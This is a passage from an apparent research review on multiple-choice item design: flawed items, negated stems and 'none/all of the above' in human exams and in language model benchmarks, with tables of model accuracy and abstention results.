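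One good argument for asking about several statements at once is that it can expose mistakes a plain question misses. In a biology study that Young and colleagues cite, up to half of the students who answered a plain question correctly would also have marked a wrong option as true if they could. Separate true-false statements can also expose these mistakes, without the clues that combination questions give. Young and colleagues recommend true-false or select-all questions for this reason.

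### "None of the above" and "all of the above"

Researchers agree most widely that "none of the above" makes questions harder. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* reports that virtually all published experiments have found this effect. One explanation, for which researchers usually cite an experiment by DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna (2014), is that the option makes test takers check every statement when they would otherwise pick the best one and move on.

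It is less clear whether "none of the above" makes a question better or worse. Downing reports that textbook authors disagree about the option, that the research is mixed, and that the prevailing advice is to leave it to highly experienced question writers. He describes the research on "all of the above" as extensive and also mixed.

We should expect mixed results if researchers average over questions in which these options play different roles. "None of the above" lowered the idealized test taker's expected score far more when it was the correct answer than when it was a distractor. An exam in which it is usually correct will therefore look much harder than one in which it rarely is. The kind of question also matters, because the option requires extra knowledge mainly after open stems such as "Which statement is true?"

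Scores on "all of the above" questions also depend on how teachers use the option. If a teacher uses it mainly when it is the correct answer, students can learn to choose it whenever they see it, and their scores go up. If it is often a distractor, the same habit lowers their scores. A study's single average for the format therefore reflects the teacher's habits as much as the option itself.

### Why pooled results conflict

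Many studies don't separate the formats. They sort questions into flawed and sound ones and compare the totals. In the best known of these studies, Downing used four medical school exams with 219 questions in total. Three judges who had not seen the results marked 100 of the questions as flawed, and 68 of those involved at least one of the formats discussed here. The most common flaw overall was an unfocused stem, which doesn't pose a clear question.

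The table shows his results alongside the number of questions with an unfocused or a negated stem, counted from his list of flaws. A few questions had both flaws.

| Exam | Flawed questions | Unfocused stem | Negated stem | Average correct, sound / flawed | Students passing, sound / flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 11 | 6 | 75% / 71% | 94% / 89% |
| B | 26 | 5 | 10 | 81% / 74% | 94% / 92% |
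| C | 28 | 23 | 4 | 73% / 58% | 85% / 50% |
| D | 19 | 4 | 10 | 69% / 69% | 72% / 73% |

Faculty experts had set the pass mark question by question, so Downing could work out which students would have passed on the sound questions alone and which on the flawed ones alone. Of the 749 results, 102 were a pass on the sound questions and a fail on the flawed ones, and 30 were the reverse. He concludes that flawed questions may have wrongly failed as many as 10–15% of students.

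That estimate is probably too high for these formats. The two halves of each exam were short, with as few as 14 questions, so some students would pass one and fail the other by chance. The 30 results in the other direction give a rough idea of how many. Subtracting them leaves 72, of which 62 came from exam C. In that exam, 23 of the 28 flawed questions had an unfocused stem and only four had a negated one. In exam D, more than half of the flawed questions were negated, and students did equally well on both halves.

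Downing also corrected the correlation between the halves for unreliability, using the same formula as above, and got 0.77 in exam C and 1.0 in exam D. Exam D, where negated questions made up the highest proportion of the flaws, thus shows the same pattern as the two Melbourne exams, with flawed and sound questions ranking students alike once random error is removed. Four exams with several flaws in each can't settle anything about negation, but they do show that most of a single total for "flawed questions" may come from one kind of flaw.

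In a 2026 conference paper, *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design*, Moore tested this idea on 1,230 questions from American medical licensing exams, third-grade mathematics exercises from China, and a university course on databases. A program checked each question for 19 flaws. Before looking at any results, Moore divided the flaws into three groups by their expected effect on test takers. He expected confusing wording, such as an ambiguous or negated stem, to slow people down, and clues to the correct answer, such as a word that appears only in the stem and the correct option, to speed them up. He made no prediction for the third group, changes to the question's structure, which includes combination questions, "none of the above" and "all of the above".

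Moore then estimated how much each group of flaws changed the average time people spent on a question, controlling for the number of options and the length of the stem and options.

| Source | Confusing wording | Clues to the key | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing (653 questions) | +14.0% | +3.7% | −2.3% |
| School mathematics (365) | +29.4% | +15.0% | +7.1% |
| University databases (212) | +18.9% | +8.1% | −3.3% |

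Only the figures for confusing wording are statistically significant. Moore had expected clues to speed people up, which would partly cancel the delay from confusing wording in studies that count all flaws together, but the clues didn't do so. Pooling the flaws hides the effect of confusing wording mainly by diluting it with flaws that have no measurable effect on time.

These figures don't measure the effect of the word "not" alone. In the mathematics and database questions, most of the confusing wording consisted of ambiguous information and unfocused stems. Only 30 of the 653 medical questions had any flaw of this kind. The result for changed structure also averages over different cases. Moore notes that a combination question may take longer because it requires several judgments, or less time if only one combination is plausible. An average near zero is compatible with both effects.

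Questions that take longer to answer don't necessarily get lower scores. The medical questions that took longer were usually harder, with a correlation of 0.53 between time and difficulty. In the mathematics exercises the correlation was only 0.06, perhaps because a child who hasn't grasped an idea can give a wrong answer quickly. Neither source showed a significant overall link between any group of flaws and the share of people who answered correctly. The database questions did show a link between flaws and difficulty, but instructors rated the difficulty and may have judged a question harder because it looked complicated.

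These studies disagree mostly because they compare different questions instead of matched pairs, group together flaws that have different effects, and measure different outcomes. The rule against combination questions has the most support. The rule against negation is based more on the risk of unfair errors than on a consistent drop in scores.

### From people to language models

Chiavaroli attributes misread questions to haste, limited working memory and the habits of trained clinicians. Language models don't skim questions under time pressure, since each pass through the model processes every word, including "not". A model that fails on negation has therefore processed the word but not used it correctly in choosing an answer.

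That could make the problem worse for evaluators. The Melbourne students' slips seem to have been spread widely enough to leave their ranking intact. But one model may mishandle "not" in every question with similar wording while another handles it well, and a consistent difference like that can reverse a ranking.

The optometrists' error may have a closer parallel in language models. The optometrists associated tinted lenses with retinitis pigmentosa so strongly that they chose that option despite the negation in the question. A model trained on text in which the two often occur together might choose it for a similar reason. If so, models would find negated questions hardest on the topics they know best, which could be tested.

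A model's accuracy on combination questions may depend heavily on whether it can reason in writing before it answers. Human studies can't be used to estimate the size of this effect, because students in an exam can always reread the question and make notes.

The statistics don't transfer easily to language models either. Discrimination and reliability are measured across a group of test takers, and the exams above had from 72 to about 300 candidates, who had studied separately. Evaluators often compare far fewer models, and many of those were trained on overlapping text or are derived from the same base model. A question that every model fails may have a discrimination of zero without being a bad question.

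Students who have answered the plain version of a question remember it when they see the negated version, so researchers have to split the class between the two versions or write new questions. An evaluator can give a model both versions if each prompt starts afresh, which makes models easier to study than people in this respect.

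## Do language models answer negated questions worse?

Many language models answer negated questions worse than plain ones, at least when they have to answer without first reasoning in writing. The best evidence comes from tests on matched pairs of plain and negated questions. In several of these tests, models that answered the plain version correctly often gave the same answer to the negated version, where it was wrong. How much worse they do depends heavily on the model and on how the negation is worded.

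### NeQA and the larger models that did worse

Language models usually improve with size and longer training. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest, described in *Inverse Scaling*, to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. One winner was NeQA, a set of 300 negated questions by Zhengping Zhou and Yuhui Zhang.

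A simple program wrote the questions by searching an existing multiple-choice dataset, OpenBookQA, for questions containing "is" and adding "not" after it. One result was "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". The negation makes the old distractor, "pigeon", the correct answer. This works only with two options. If the list also included "trout" and "oak", three of the four answers would be right.

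Small models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Once training exceeded roughly 10²² arithmetic operations, many models fell below 50%, including DeepMind's Gopher, OpenAI's GPT-3 and all the Anthropic models in the contest. One series of GPT-3 models, which had extra training on highly rated answers, got worse and then better as size increased. Google's largest PaLM model did slightly better than the next largest but still worse than the smallest.

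McKenzie and colleagues think that the larger models had learned an easier task, connecting beagles with dogs, before they could manage the harder one of applying the "not". A short calculation shows why this makes scores fall. Let a be a model's accuracy on the plain two-option questions and m the share of negated questions on which it fails to apply the "not". Its expected accuracy on the negated questions is

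(1 − m) × a + m × (1 − a)

If the model never applies the "not", m is 1 and its accuracy on the negated questions is 1 − a. When such a model improves from 60% to 90% on the plain questions, its score on the negated ones drops from 40% to 10%, although it has lost no ability. This fits the prediction drawn from the optometrists' error, that models would do worst on negated questions about the topics they know best.

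Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, tested this account on an enlarged NeQA with 1,718 questions. They separately measured how well models answered the original questions and how well they told an original question from its negated version. Larger models were steadily better at answering the original questions, but the ability to tell the two versions apart stayed low in small models and then rose sharply with size. Before that rise, models gave the same answer to both versions, so extra knowledge lowered their NeQA score instead of raising it, as it did afterward.

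The size at which this happened depended on the prompt. With only the question in the prompt, three of the four model families got worse as they grew. With worked examples that included written reasoning, all four got better. GPT-3's performance fell with size when it was given the question alone, fell and then recovered when the researchers added a hint, and rose throughout with worked examples. Zhang and colleagues drew their 100 test questions from a pool on which larger models did clearly better in the un-negated form, so these trends are probably sharper than they would be on ordinary questions.

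Other tests from the same period gave similar results. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on completing sentences such as "Baseball isn't a type of" and measured how often their most likely words would fit only if the negation were removed. Larger models in the GPT-Neo and OPT families made this mistake more often than smaller ones. It became much more common when the affirmative sentence came first in the prompt, because the models tended to repeat it. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, most models did no better than chance when negation was involved, and the exceptions had all been trained to follow instructions.

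### Where the processing fails

The early studies compared only models' answers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also examined the internal computations of six open base models, which have not been trained as assistants and have about seven billion parameters each. The test has 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, made from 162 questions in four wordings. One pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The researchers compare the probabilities of two possible next words, here "frog" and "dog", and count the answer as correct if the word that fits is more probable. Guessing would score 50%.

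The table shows results from a version of the test that averages over several suitable words for each sentence. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which the "not" shifts the model's preference towards the words that fit the negated sentence.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.5% | 54.6% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.7% | 64.2% | 97.8% |
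| Qwen3 | 88.7% | 64.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.6% | 55.7% | 98.5% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 95.8% | 52.8% | 97.8% |
| OLMo-2 | 97.4% | 60.8% | 98.9% |

Llama-3.1's sensitivity shows that it wasn't guessing, despite its score of 54.6%. The "not" moved the probabilities in the right direction in nearly every pair, so these models don't ignore negation, but it often didn't move them far enough. Suppose a model rates "frog" 20 times as probable as "dog" after the affirmative sentence and twice as probable after the negated one. The "not" has had a large effect, yet the model still continues with "frog".

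Zhou and colleagues then traced how the "not" affects the answer. In each layer of a language model, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier words to later ones. By the fourth layer, the researchers could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal state at the word "amphibian" whether a "not" came before it. In Llama-3.1, which has 32 layers, attention around layer 14 carries a representation of the negated idea to the end of the sentence. For example, after "not gas", this representation favors the word "solid". The researchers found such representations in more than 80% of examples, and in more than 30% they also found that the model suppressed words related to the original idea.

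Slightly later, around layer 17, other parts of the attention mechanism promote words that often occur with the original idea, such as "frog" with "amphibian", and this can outweigh the negation. Disabling attention to earlier words from that layer onwards raised Llama-3.1's negated accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8%, measured with a single pair of words per sentence. The same change raised the other five models' accuracy by between 8 and 21 points.

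These gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the best layer for each model using the same sentences they measured the gains on. Even so, no model got above 69% on negated sentences, so the late associations explain only part of the failure. The behavior seems to form early in training. In saved versions of OLMo-2, accuracy on negated sentences fell sharply and then partly recovered as training went on, much as NeQA scores fell and then recovered with size in some model families.

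Completing a sentence differs from answering a multiple-choice question, where the options are given. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to an evaluator's situation in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. They had four instruction-trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answer questions from four benchmarks, then asked each model either "Is the proposed answer correct?" or "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

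The researchers measured performance with the AUROC, which is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. On the negated question, the models' own verdicts reached only 0.665. A simple formula fitted to the models' internal states under the ordinary question reached 0.815 on that question but 0.650 on the negated one. After the researchers removed the part of the internal state that changes with the instruction, the formula reached 0.802 on the negated question.

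So the information about whether an answer was right remained almost as easy to read as before, while the models' verdicts became unreliable. When Jang and colleagues artificially strengthened this signal, the verdicts shifted towards "correct", which suggests that the signal plays a part in them rather than merely being readable. A model can therefore score low on negated questions even when it has judged the content well.

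### "Incorrect", "not correct" and "does it not follow"

How a question is negated can matter more than whether it is negated. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". One prompt states that Savir must be at the party and asks whether it is true that he will probably be there. The correct answer is "yes". The negated version asks whether this is false, so the correct answer becomes "no".

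The prompt contains every fact the model needs, so gaps in factual knowledge can't explain the errors. The researchers turned off written reasoning for models that allowed it and scored only the first word of each answer. The table shows average accuracy across all models.

| Affirmative question | Accuracy | Negated question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that…? | 71.0% | Is it false that…? | 58.4% |
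| Is it correct that…? | 69.9% | Is it incorrect that…? | 56.0% |
| Is it probable that…? | 71.4% | Is it not probable that…? | 56.5% |
| Is it valid to conclude that…? | 67.6% | Is it invalid to conclude that…? | 48.8% |
| Does it follow that…? | 67.7% | Does it not follow that…? | 29.2% |

Hasan and colleagues also compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid". Accuracy was 52.3% with the first pair and 33.6% with the second. Some of the strongest models had the largest gaps. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%.

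Sonnet's score of 17.5% is far below chance, so it usually gave the answer opposite to the key. The ambiguous wording may explain this. English speakers often use "Is it not correct that…?" to invite agreement, in which case "yes" means that it is correct. In the key, "yes" has the opposite meaning. Sonnet answered "yes" to 84.5% of these questions. If the key had been based on the first reading, Sonnet would have scored 82.5%, slightly above its score with "incorrect" and "invalid".

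Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity, but they didn't test any people, so we don't know how many would agree with their answer key. One result fits this explanation poorly. Average accuracy on "Is it not probable that…?" was 56.5%, close to the figures for "false" and "incorrect", even though this wording can invite agreement just as easily.

At least one model had hardly any trouble with negation itself. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, correctly answered practically all the questions worded with "valid" and "invalid", but only half of those worded with "does it follow" and "does it not follow". An evaluator who used only the second pair of wordings would have concluded that the model couldn't handle negation.

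These figures don't carry over directly to multiple-choice exams. "Which of these statements is not correct?" can't be read as an invitation to agree, so the gap between "incorrect" and "not correct" is probably much smaller in these questions. The ambiguity matters more in yes-or-no questions, which some benchmarks use to test single statements.

The study also shows that a tendency to answer "yes" can look like a failure to handle negation. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, answers "yes" to almost everything. On valid inferences, it scored 99.7% with affirmative questions and 16.0% with negated ones, an apparent penalty of 84 points. On invalid inferences, where the correct answers are reversed, it scored 3.0% with affirmative questions and 87.8% with negated ones. Averaged over both kinds of inference, negation made no difference.

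A fair test therefore needs equal numbers of negated questions with the answers "yes" and "no". Hasan and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy separately on the two groups and reporting the lower figure. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50% on this measure. Models that favor one letter cause a similar problem in multiple-choice tests, so Zhang and colleagues split NeQA's correct answers evenly between A and B.

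### Why comparisons within a benchmark mislead

Sorting an existing benchmark into negated and plain questions is much easier than writing matched pairs. Son, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this with *KMMLU*, a benchmark of 35,030 questions from Korean exams, mostly for professional licenses. None of the six models they compared did worse on the negated questions.

| Model | Negated questions | Other questions |
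|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 40.2% | 40.1% |
| Yi-34B | 47.3% | 42.4% |
| Qwen-72B | 53.6% | 48.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 55.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.6% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4 | 65.5% | 57.9% |

Son and colleagues point out that exam writers use negation mostly in questions about facts, which models answer correctly more often than questions that require a procedure such as a calculation. About 46% of the questions in the humanities and social sciences were negated, compared with about 20% in science and engineering. Mathematics, the subject on which most models scored lowest, had no negated questions. The researchers don't conclude that negation helps models, or that it is easier in Korean.

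This can hide a real penalty. In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 history questions, 40 of them negated, and 100 mathematics questions, all plain. In history, a model gets 80% of the plain questions right and 72% of the negated ones, so negation lowers its score by 8 points. In mathematics, it gets 50% right. Over the whole benchmark, it scores 72% on negated questions and 61% on plain ones, so negation appears to raise its score by 11 points.

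In KMMLU, broad subject areas probably explain only a small part of the gap. GPT-4's averages for the four areas ranged from 57.7% to 63.7%. If the areas were equally large, their different shares of negated questions would produce a gap of about one point, but the actual gap is nearly eight. The rest must come from differences between subjects or individual questions within each area.

The way Son and colleagues chose the questions may also contribute. Their test set consists of the questions that human candidates most often got wrong. Some negated questions may have been included because candidates overlooked the "not". If so, they would be easier in content than the plain questions in the set, and a model that read the stem correctly would do better on them.

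*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite using a benchmark built from University of Zurich law exams. The models tested included recent reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. All models did worse on the negatively phrased questions, and the reasoning models' scores dropped the most. This matters because most of the other evidence comes from models that had to answer immediately, and because written reasoning reversed the trend on NeQA.

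But these questions are not matched pairs either, so the negated ones may cover harder law. They are also combination questions, with stems such as "Which of the following statements are incorrect?" To answer, a model has to judge up to five statements, pick out the false ones instead of the true ones, and find the answer option that lists them. The drop could come from the negation, the combinations, or having to handle both at once.

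A model can only lose points on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, so a larger drop does not mean that reasoning models are worse at negation. Suppose two models each miss the "not" in one question out of ten and then always choose a wrong option. A model that would otherwise score 90% loses 9 points, while one that would otherwise score 50% loses 5.

Law exams of this kind could supply the missing matched pairs. Fan and colleagues store each statement separately and use a program to combine them into sets. An evaluator could therefore ask which of five statements are correct, then ask which of the same five are incorrect, and both questions would require the same legal knowledge. The answer options would have to be written carefully, because the correct answer to one question consists of the statements left out of the correct answer to the other.

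### Ignored negation, clumsy wording or missing knowledge?

A model may get a negated question wrong because it failed to apply the "not", because the wording was clumsy or ambiguous, or because it didn't know the answer. These three causes produce different results on matched pairs of two-option questions.

| Cause | Plain version | Negated version | After clearer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "not" has too little effect | High score | Well below the plain score, often below chance | Little change |
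| The wording is clumsy or ambiguous | High score | Low score, and people also disagree with the key | Large improvement |
| The model lacks the knowledge | Near chance | Near chance | No change |

Missing knowledge can't explain the main results on matched pairs. Larger models answered more of the plain versions of NeQA's questions correctly but did worse on the negated ones. The base models Zhou and colleagues tested scored around 90% or higher on the affirmative sentences. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, the models' internal states still distinguished right answers from wrong ones when their verdicts no longer reliably did.

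Clumsy wording is harder to rule out for NeQA. McKenzie and colleagues say the program's phrasing can be slightly odd, but people gave the intended answer to 98% of the questions in a sample of at least 50, so the meaning was clear to them. The enlarged version has stranger questions, such as "Child does not want?", with "marriage" as the key and "love" as the distractor. Zhang and colleagues checked and edited the questions by hand, but this one is not really a factual question, and a model could get it wrong without being weak at negation.

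The sentences about amphibians and other categories read more naturally, but the base models still failed on about 36% to 47% of the negated ones. The best explanation for those failures is that the "not" had only a weak effect on the models. Wording seems to matter more for the strongest models in the study of probability words. They did fairly well with "incorrect" and "invalid", and their scores dropped sharply mainly on phrases that an English speaker could reasonably interpret the opposite way.

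Ordinary exam questions have four or five options, and missing knowledge is again a plausible cause. Knowing that a beagle is a dog is enough to answer both versions of a two-option question about beagles. In the solar system questions from the start, however, the plain version depends on the size of Jupiter and the negated one on the size of Venus. A model that knows only Jupiter's size will do worse on the negated question even if it understands "not" perfectly.

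In such cases, an evaluator can learn little from the wrong answer alone. Every distractor in the negated question is a true statement, so a model that missed the "not" and a model that guessed can choose the same letter. The evaluator can ask the model to judge each statement separately. If it judges all four correctly but still misses the negated question, it had the knowledge it needed. The evaluator can then replace the stem with "Exactly one of these statements is false. Which one?" If the model answers this version correctly, and does the same on other questions of this kind, the original wording was a large part of the problem.

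## What happens when "none of the above" or "all of the above" is an option?

Language models lose many points when "none of the above" replaces the correct answer, but only a few when it replaces a wrong one. Some researchers think the large drop shows that models had memorized the answers, and others think it shows that models can't reject a list of bad options. Part of the drop comes from questions that the replacement makes invalid. The only test of "all of the above" was limited and always used it as a wrong answer.

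### Replacing an option with "none of the above"

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues tested 28 models on questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. They compared the original questions with two altered versions. In one, "none of the above" replaces the correct option and so becomes the correct answer. In the other, it replaces a randomly chosen wrong option, and the correct answer stays the same. The models reasoned in writing before they answered.

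| Model | Plain | "None of the above" is the key | "None of the above" is a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4% | 59.2% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2% | 48.7% | 82.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 20.6% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.2% | 38.5% | 74.5% |
| Average of all 28 | 73.8% | 35.0% | 67.4% |

DeepSeek-V3 had the highest score when "none of the above" was the correct answer, but it still lost 25 points. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 2 9B had the same score before the replacement and ended up 18 points apart after it, so the replacement lowers some models' scores more than others'.

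When "none of the above" was a distractor, every model scored slightly lower, by 6.4 points on average. The idealized test taker from the earlier calculations lost about 7 points here, so the models' small drop may need no special explanation. But when "none of the above" was the correct answer, the models lost 39 points, while the idealized test taker lost only 26. Students in the experiment by DiBattista and colleagues lost about 20.

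The models therefore seem to avoid "none of the above", though not completely. If they chose it only after ruling out every other option, the distractor version would be easier than the plain one, because only two wrong options could mislead them.

The drop was more than three times as large in business ethics as in mathematics. The paper's abstract gives 48.1% for business ethics and 14.6% for mathematics, while its analysis by subject gives 66.3% for business ethics and 18% for college mathematics. Tam and colleagues explain that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and then see that it isn't listed, but in business ethics it has to weigh the options against one another. This fits the earlier point that "none of the above" requires extra knowledge mainly when a test taker can't work out an answer before reading the options.

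Discrimination was higher when "none of the above" was an option. Tam and colleagues measured discrimination as the share of correct answers among the top 27% of models minus the share among the bottom 27%. In science and mathematics, it rose from 0.37 to 0.47 when "none of the above" was the correct answer and to 0.40 when it was a distractor. The other subject areas followed the same pattern.

That doesn't make these better questions. The replacement leaves fewer questions that nearly every model answers correctly, and such questions can't separate strong models from weak ones. Strong models may also choose "none of the above" more readily, in which case the option separates them from weak models for a reason other than subject knowledge.

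The exact wording of the option also matters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose the correct answer 32.3% of the time when it was worded "None of the above", but only 13.4% of the time when it was worded "Answer not found". GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 47.6% to 37.6%. Since the phrases mean nearly the same thing, a lack of knowledge can't explain all of the accuracy these models lose on such questions.

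### Can training fix it?

Tam and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on questions with "none of the above", sometimes as the correct answer and sometimes as a distractor. They trained one version on correct worked answers (supervised fine-tuning) and another on pairs of correct and incorrect answers (preference training). They trained a comparison model on questions without the option, then tested all three on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

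| Test | Comparison model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, plain | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| MMLU, option is the key | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| MMLU, option is a distractor | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| GPQA, plain | 31.3% | 32.3% | 29.8% |
| GPQA, option is the key | 18.2% | 24.2% | 38.9% |
| GPQA, option is a distractor | 39.0% | 34.9% | 30.0% |

Preference training doubled the score on MMLU questions where the option was the key, but it cost 9 points where the option was a distractor. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often "none of the above" is correct. Suppose it is the key in a quarter of the questions, as it would be if the evaluator replaced one of four options at random. The comparison model would then score

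0.25 × 28.5 + 0.75 × 64.1 = 55.2%

and the model with preference training

0.25 × 57.7 + 0.75 × 54.7 = 55.5%

On GPQA, the same calculation gives a drop from 33.8% to 32.2%. The training made the model much more likely to choose "none of the above", but it probably didn't make the model much better at telling when that option was correct.

### "All of the above"

Tam and colleagues added "all of the above" to the same MMLU questions as a fifth option, always as an incorrect answer. The models' scores on this version correlated at 0.990 with their scores on the original questions, so their ranking barely changed. When "none of the above" was the correct answer, the correlation was 0.869.

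This was an easy test because only one of the original options is correct in these questions, so a model can reject "all of the above" as soon as it recognizes any other option as wrong. A high correlation also doesn't show that adding the option was harmless, because the correlation would stay the same if every model lost five points.

The experiment does not test questions where "all of the above" is the correct answer. A model may infer that answer from two true statements, as a person can, or it may pick the first true statement it recognizes and get the question wrong despite knowing that all of them are true. Testing this would require questions in which every other option is true, and an evaluator can't make those by replacing the correct answer in an ordinary question.

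### Other replacement tests

In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) replaced a randomly chosen option with "none of the above" in questions from seven benchmarks, then tested 18 open-weight models. The models lost 12.1 points on average, with individual losses ranging from 7 to 20 points.

This average mixes two very different effects, because "none of the above" is the correct answer in some questions and a distractor in the rest. On a four-option test built the same way, the models in Tam and colleagues' study would have lost 0.25 × 38.8 + 0.75 × 6.4 = 14.5 points, close to the WiCkeD result. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and prompts, and because WiCkeD includes MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, so the correct option is replaced less often there.

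Written reasoning made little difference to the average loss. On the versions of MMLU and similar tests that Elhady and colleagues used for this comparison, models lost an average of 5.6 points when they answered directly and 5.2 when they reasoned first. The loss varied much more from model to model. With written reasoning, the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5 14B lost 1.4 points, while the base version of Qwen2.5 7B lost 14.6.

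In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and replaced the correct answer with "none of the other answers". A clinician checked whether the new option was correct, and they kept the 68 questions that passed. All six models did worse on the altered questions, even though they reasoned in writing. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, had the smallest drops. With so few questions, the sizes of the drops are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 3 to 19 points.

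These studies mostly looked at which option a model chose. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared how well models answer different types of question, and also had people check every step of the models' written reasoning. They gave five models 300 arithmetic word problems, each with four numbers to choose from and "something else" as the fifth option.

| Model | Correct choice, "something else" never the key | Correct choice, "something else" always the key | Correct reasoning, "something else" always the key |
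|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 97.7% | 92.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.7% | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.3% | 19.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 67.3% | 2.0% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 5.3% | 42.0% |

GPT-3.5 calculated the right number in 80% of the problems but chose "something else" in only 17%. Some models repeatedly redid their calculation to try to reach one of the listed numbers. GPT-4o did not have this problem with arithmetic.

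The option can also hide mistakes. On a second set of problems, which required following a chain of facts, GPT-4o chose "something else" correctly 83.7% of the time, but its reasoning was correct in only 41.8% of cases. When the right answer isn't listed, a model that reaches a wrong answer that isn't listed either will still choose the correct option. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that the model solved the problem.

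### Letting models decline to answer

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option without replacing it. The model could pick one of the remaining options or write "ABSTAIN". Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong answer lost 1 and abstaining earned 0. The prompt also included an instruction to abstain if none of the choices was correct. Most questions were ten-option mathematics problems from MMLU-Pro.

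The study uses five measures. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly in their original form, with the key still present. When the key has been removed, the abstention rate is the share of valid responses in which the model abstains, and the invalid forced-choice rate is the share in which it picks a wrong option. These two rates add up to 100%.

A model may pick a wrong option because it doesn't know the answer, so Kim and Jung recalculated both rates using only the questions that the model had answered correctly in all three runs on the original version. A wrong choice on these questions is much less likely to be due to missing knowledge.

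| Model | Accuracy, key present | Wrong choices, key removed | Wrong choices, reliably solved questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, mixed subjects | 94.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |

Gemini 3.0 Flash abstained on 90.1% of the mathematics questions and GPT-5 mini on 85.6%. Their error rates were barely lower on the questions they solved reliably, so inability to solve the questions explains few of the errors. On the 340 MMLU questions in the last row, which cover many subjects, GPT-5 mini picked a wrong option for 42% of those it had solved reliably, more than three times its rate in mathematics. The two sets also differ in their number of options, so subject matter may not fully explain the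 difference.

The instructions mattered more than the size of the penalty. When the prompt gave only the scoring rule, without saying that all the choices might be wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate on reliably solved questions rose from 9.1% to 31.2%. Changing the penalty to half a point or two points changed the error rate by at most about one percentage point.

The scoring rule itself may encourage some of these choices. If a model thinks an option has probability p of being the answer the examiner wants, picking it earns on average

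4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

which is positive whenever p is above 0.2. A model that suspects a misprint therefore has a reason to gamble, even if it has solved the problem correctly.

One of GPT-5 mini's responses looks like such a gamble. The model calculated that the answer to a graph theory problem was 3 and noted that 3 was not among the choices. It then turned to a related problem whose answer is 6 and concluded that "the intended answer must be 6." In another response, it calculated a sum of about 1.582 and picked 1.618 as the closest number. Both choices violate the instruction to abstain, but neither shows that the model failed to detect the missing answer.

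A model that always abstained would score perfectly when the key is missing, so it also matters how often models decline questions that do have a correct option. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured both errors on questions about long passages, with "none of these" as a printed option and without extended reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong answer in 10.3% of the questions whose key was missing and chose "none of these" in 18.0% of the questions whose key was present. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, these rates were 12.0% and 27.0%. Gemma 3 27B made the first error more often than the second, at 55.3% and 8.7%. A test that only removed the correct answer would show that the Gemini models are better than Gemma at rejecting wrong options, but not that they also reject more correct ones.

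How the prompt offers "none" as an answer also has a large effect. When "none of these" was on the list, Qwen3-8B picked a wrong answer in 45.7% of the questions that had no other correct option. The rate was 97.5% when the instructions allowed the answer "none" but the list didn't include it.

### Did the models memorize the answers?

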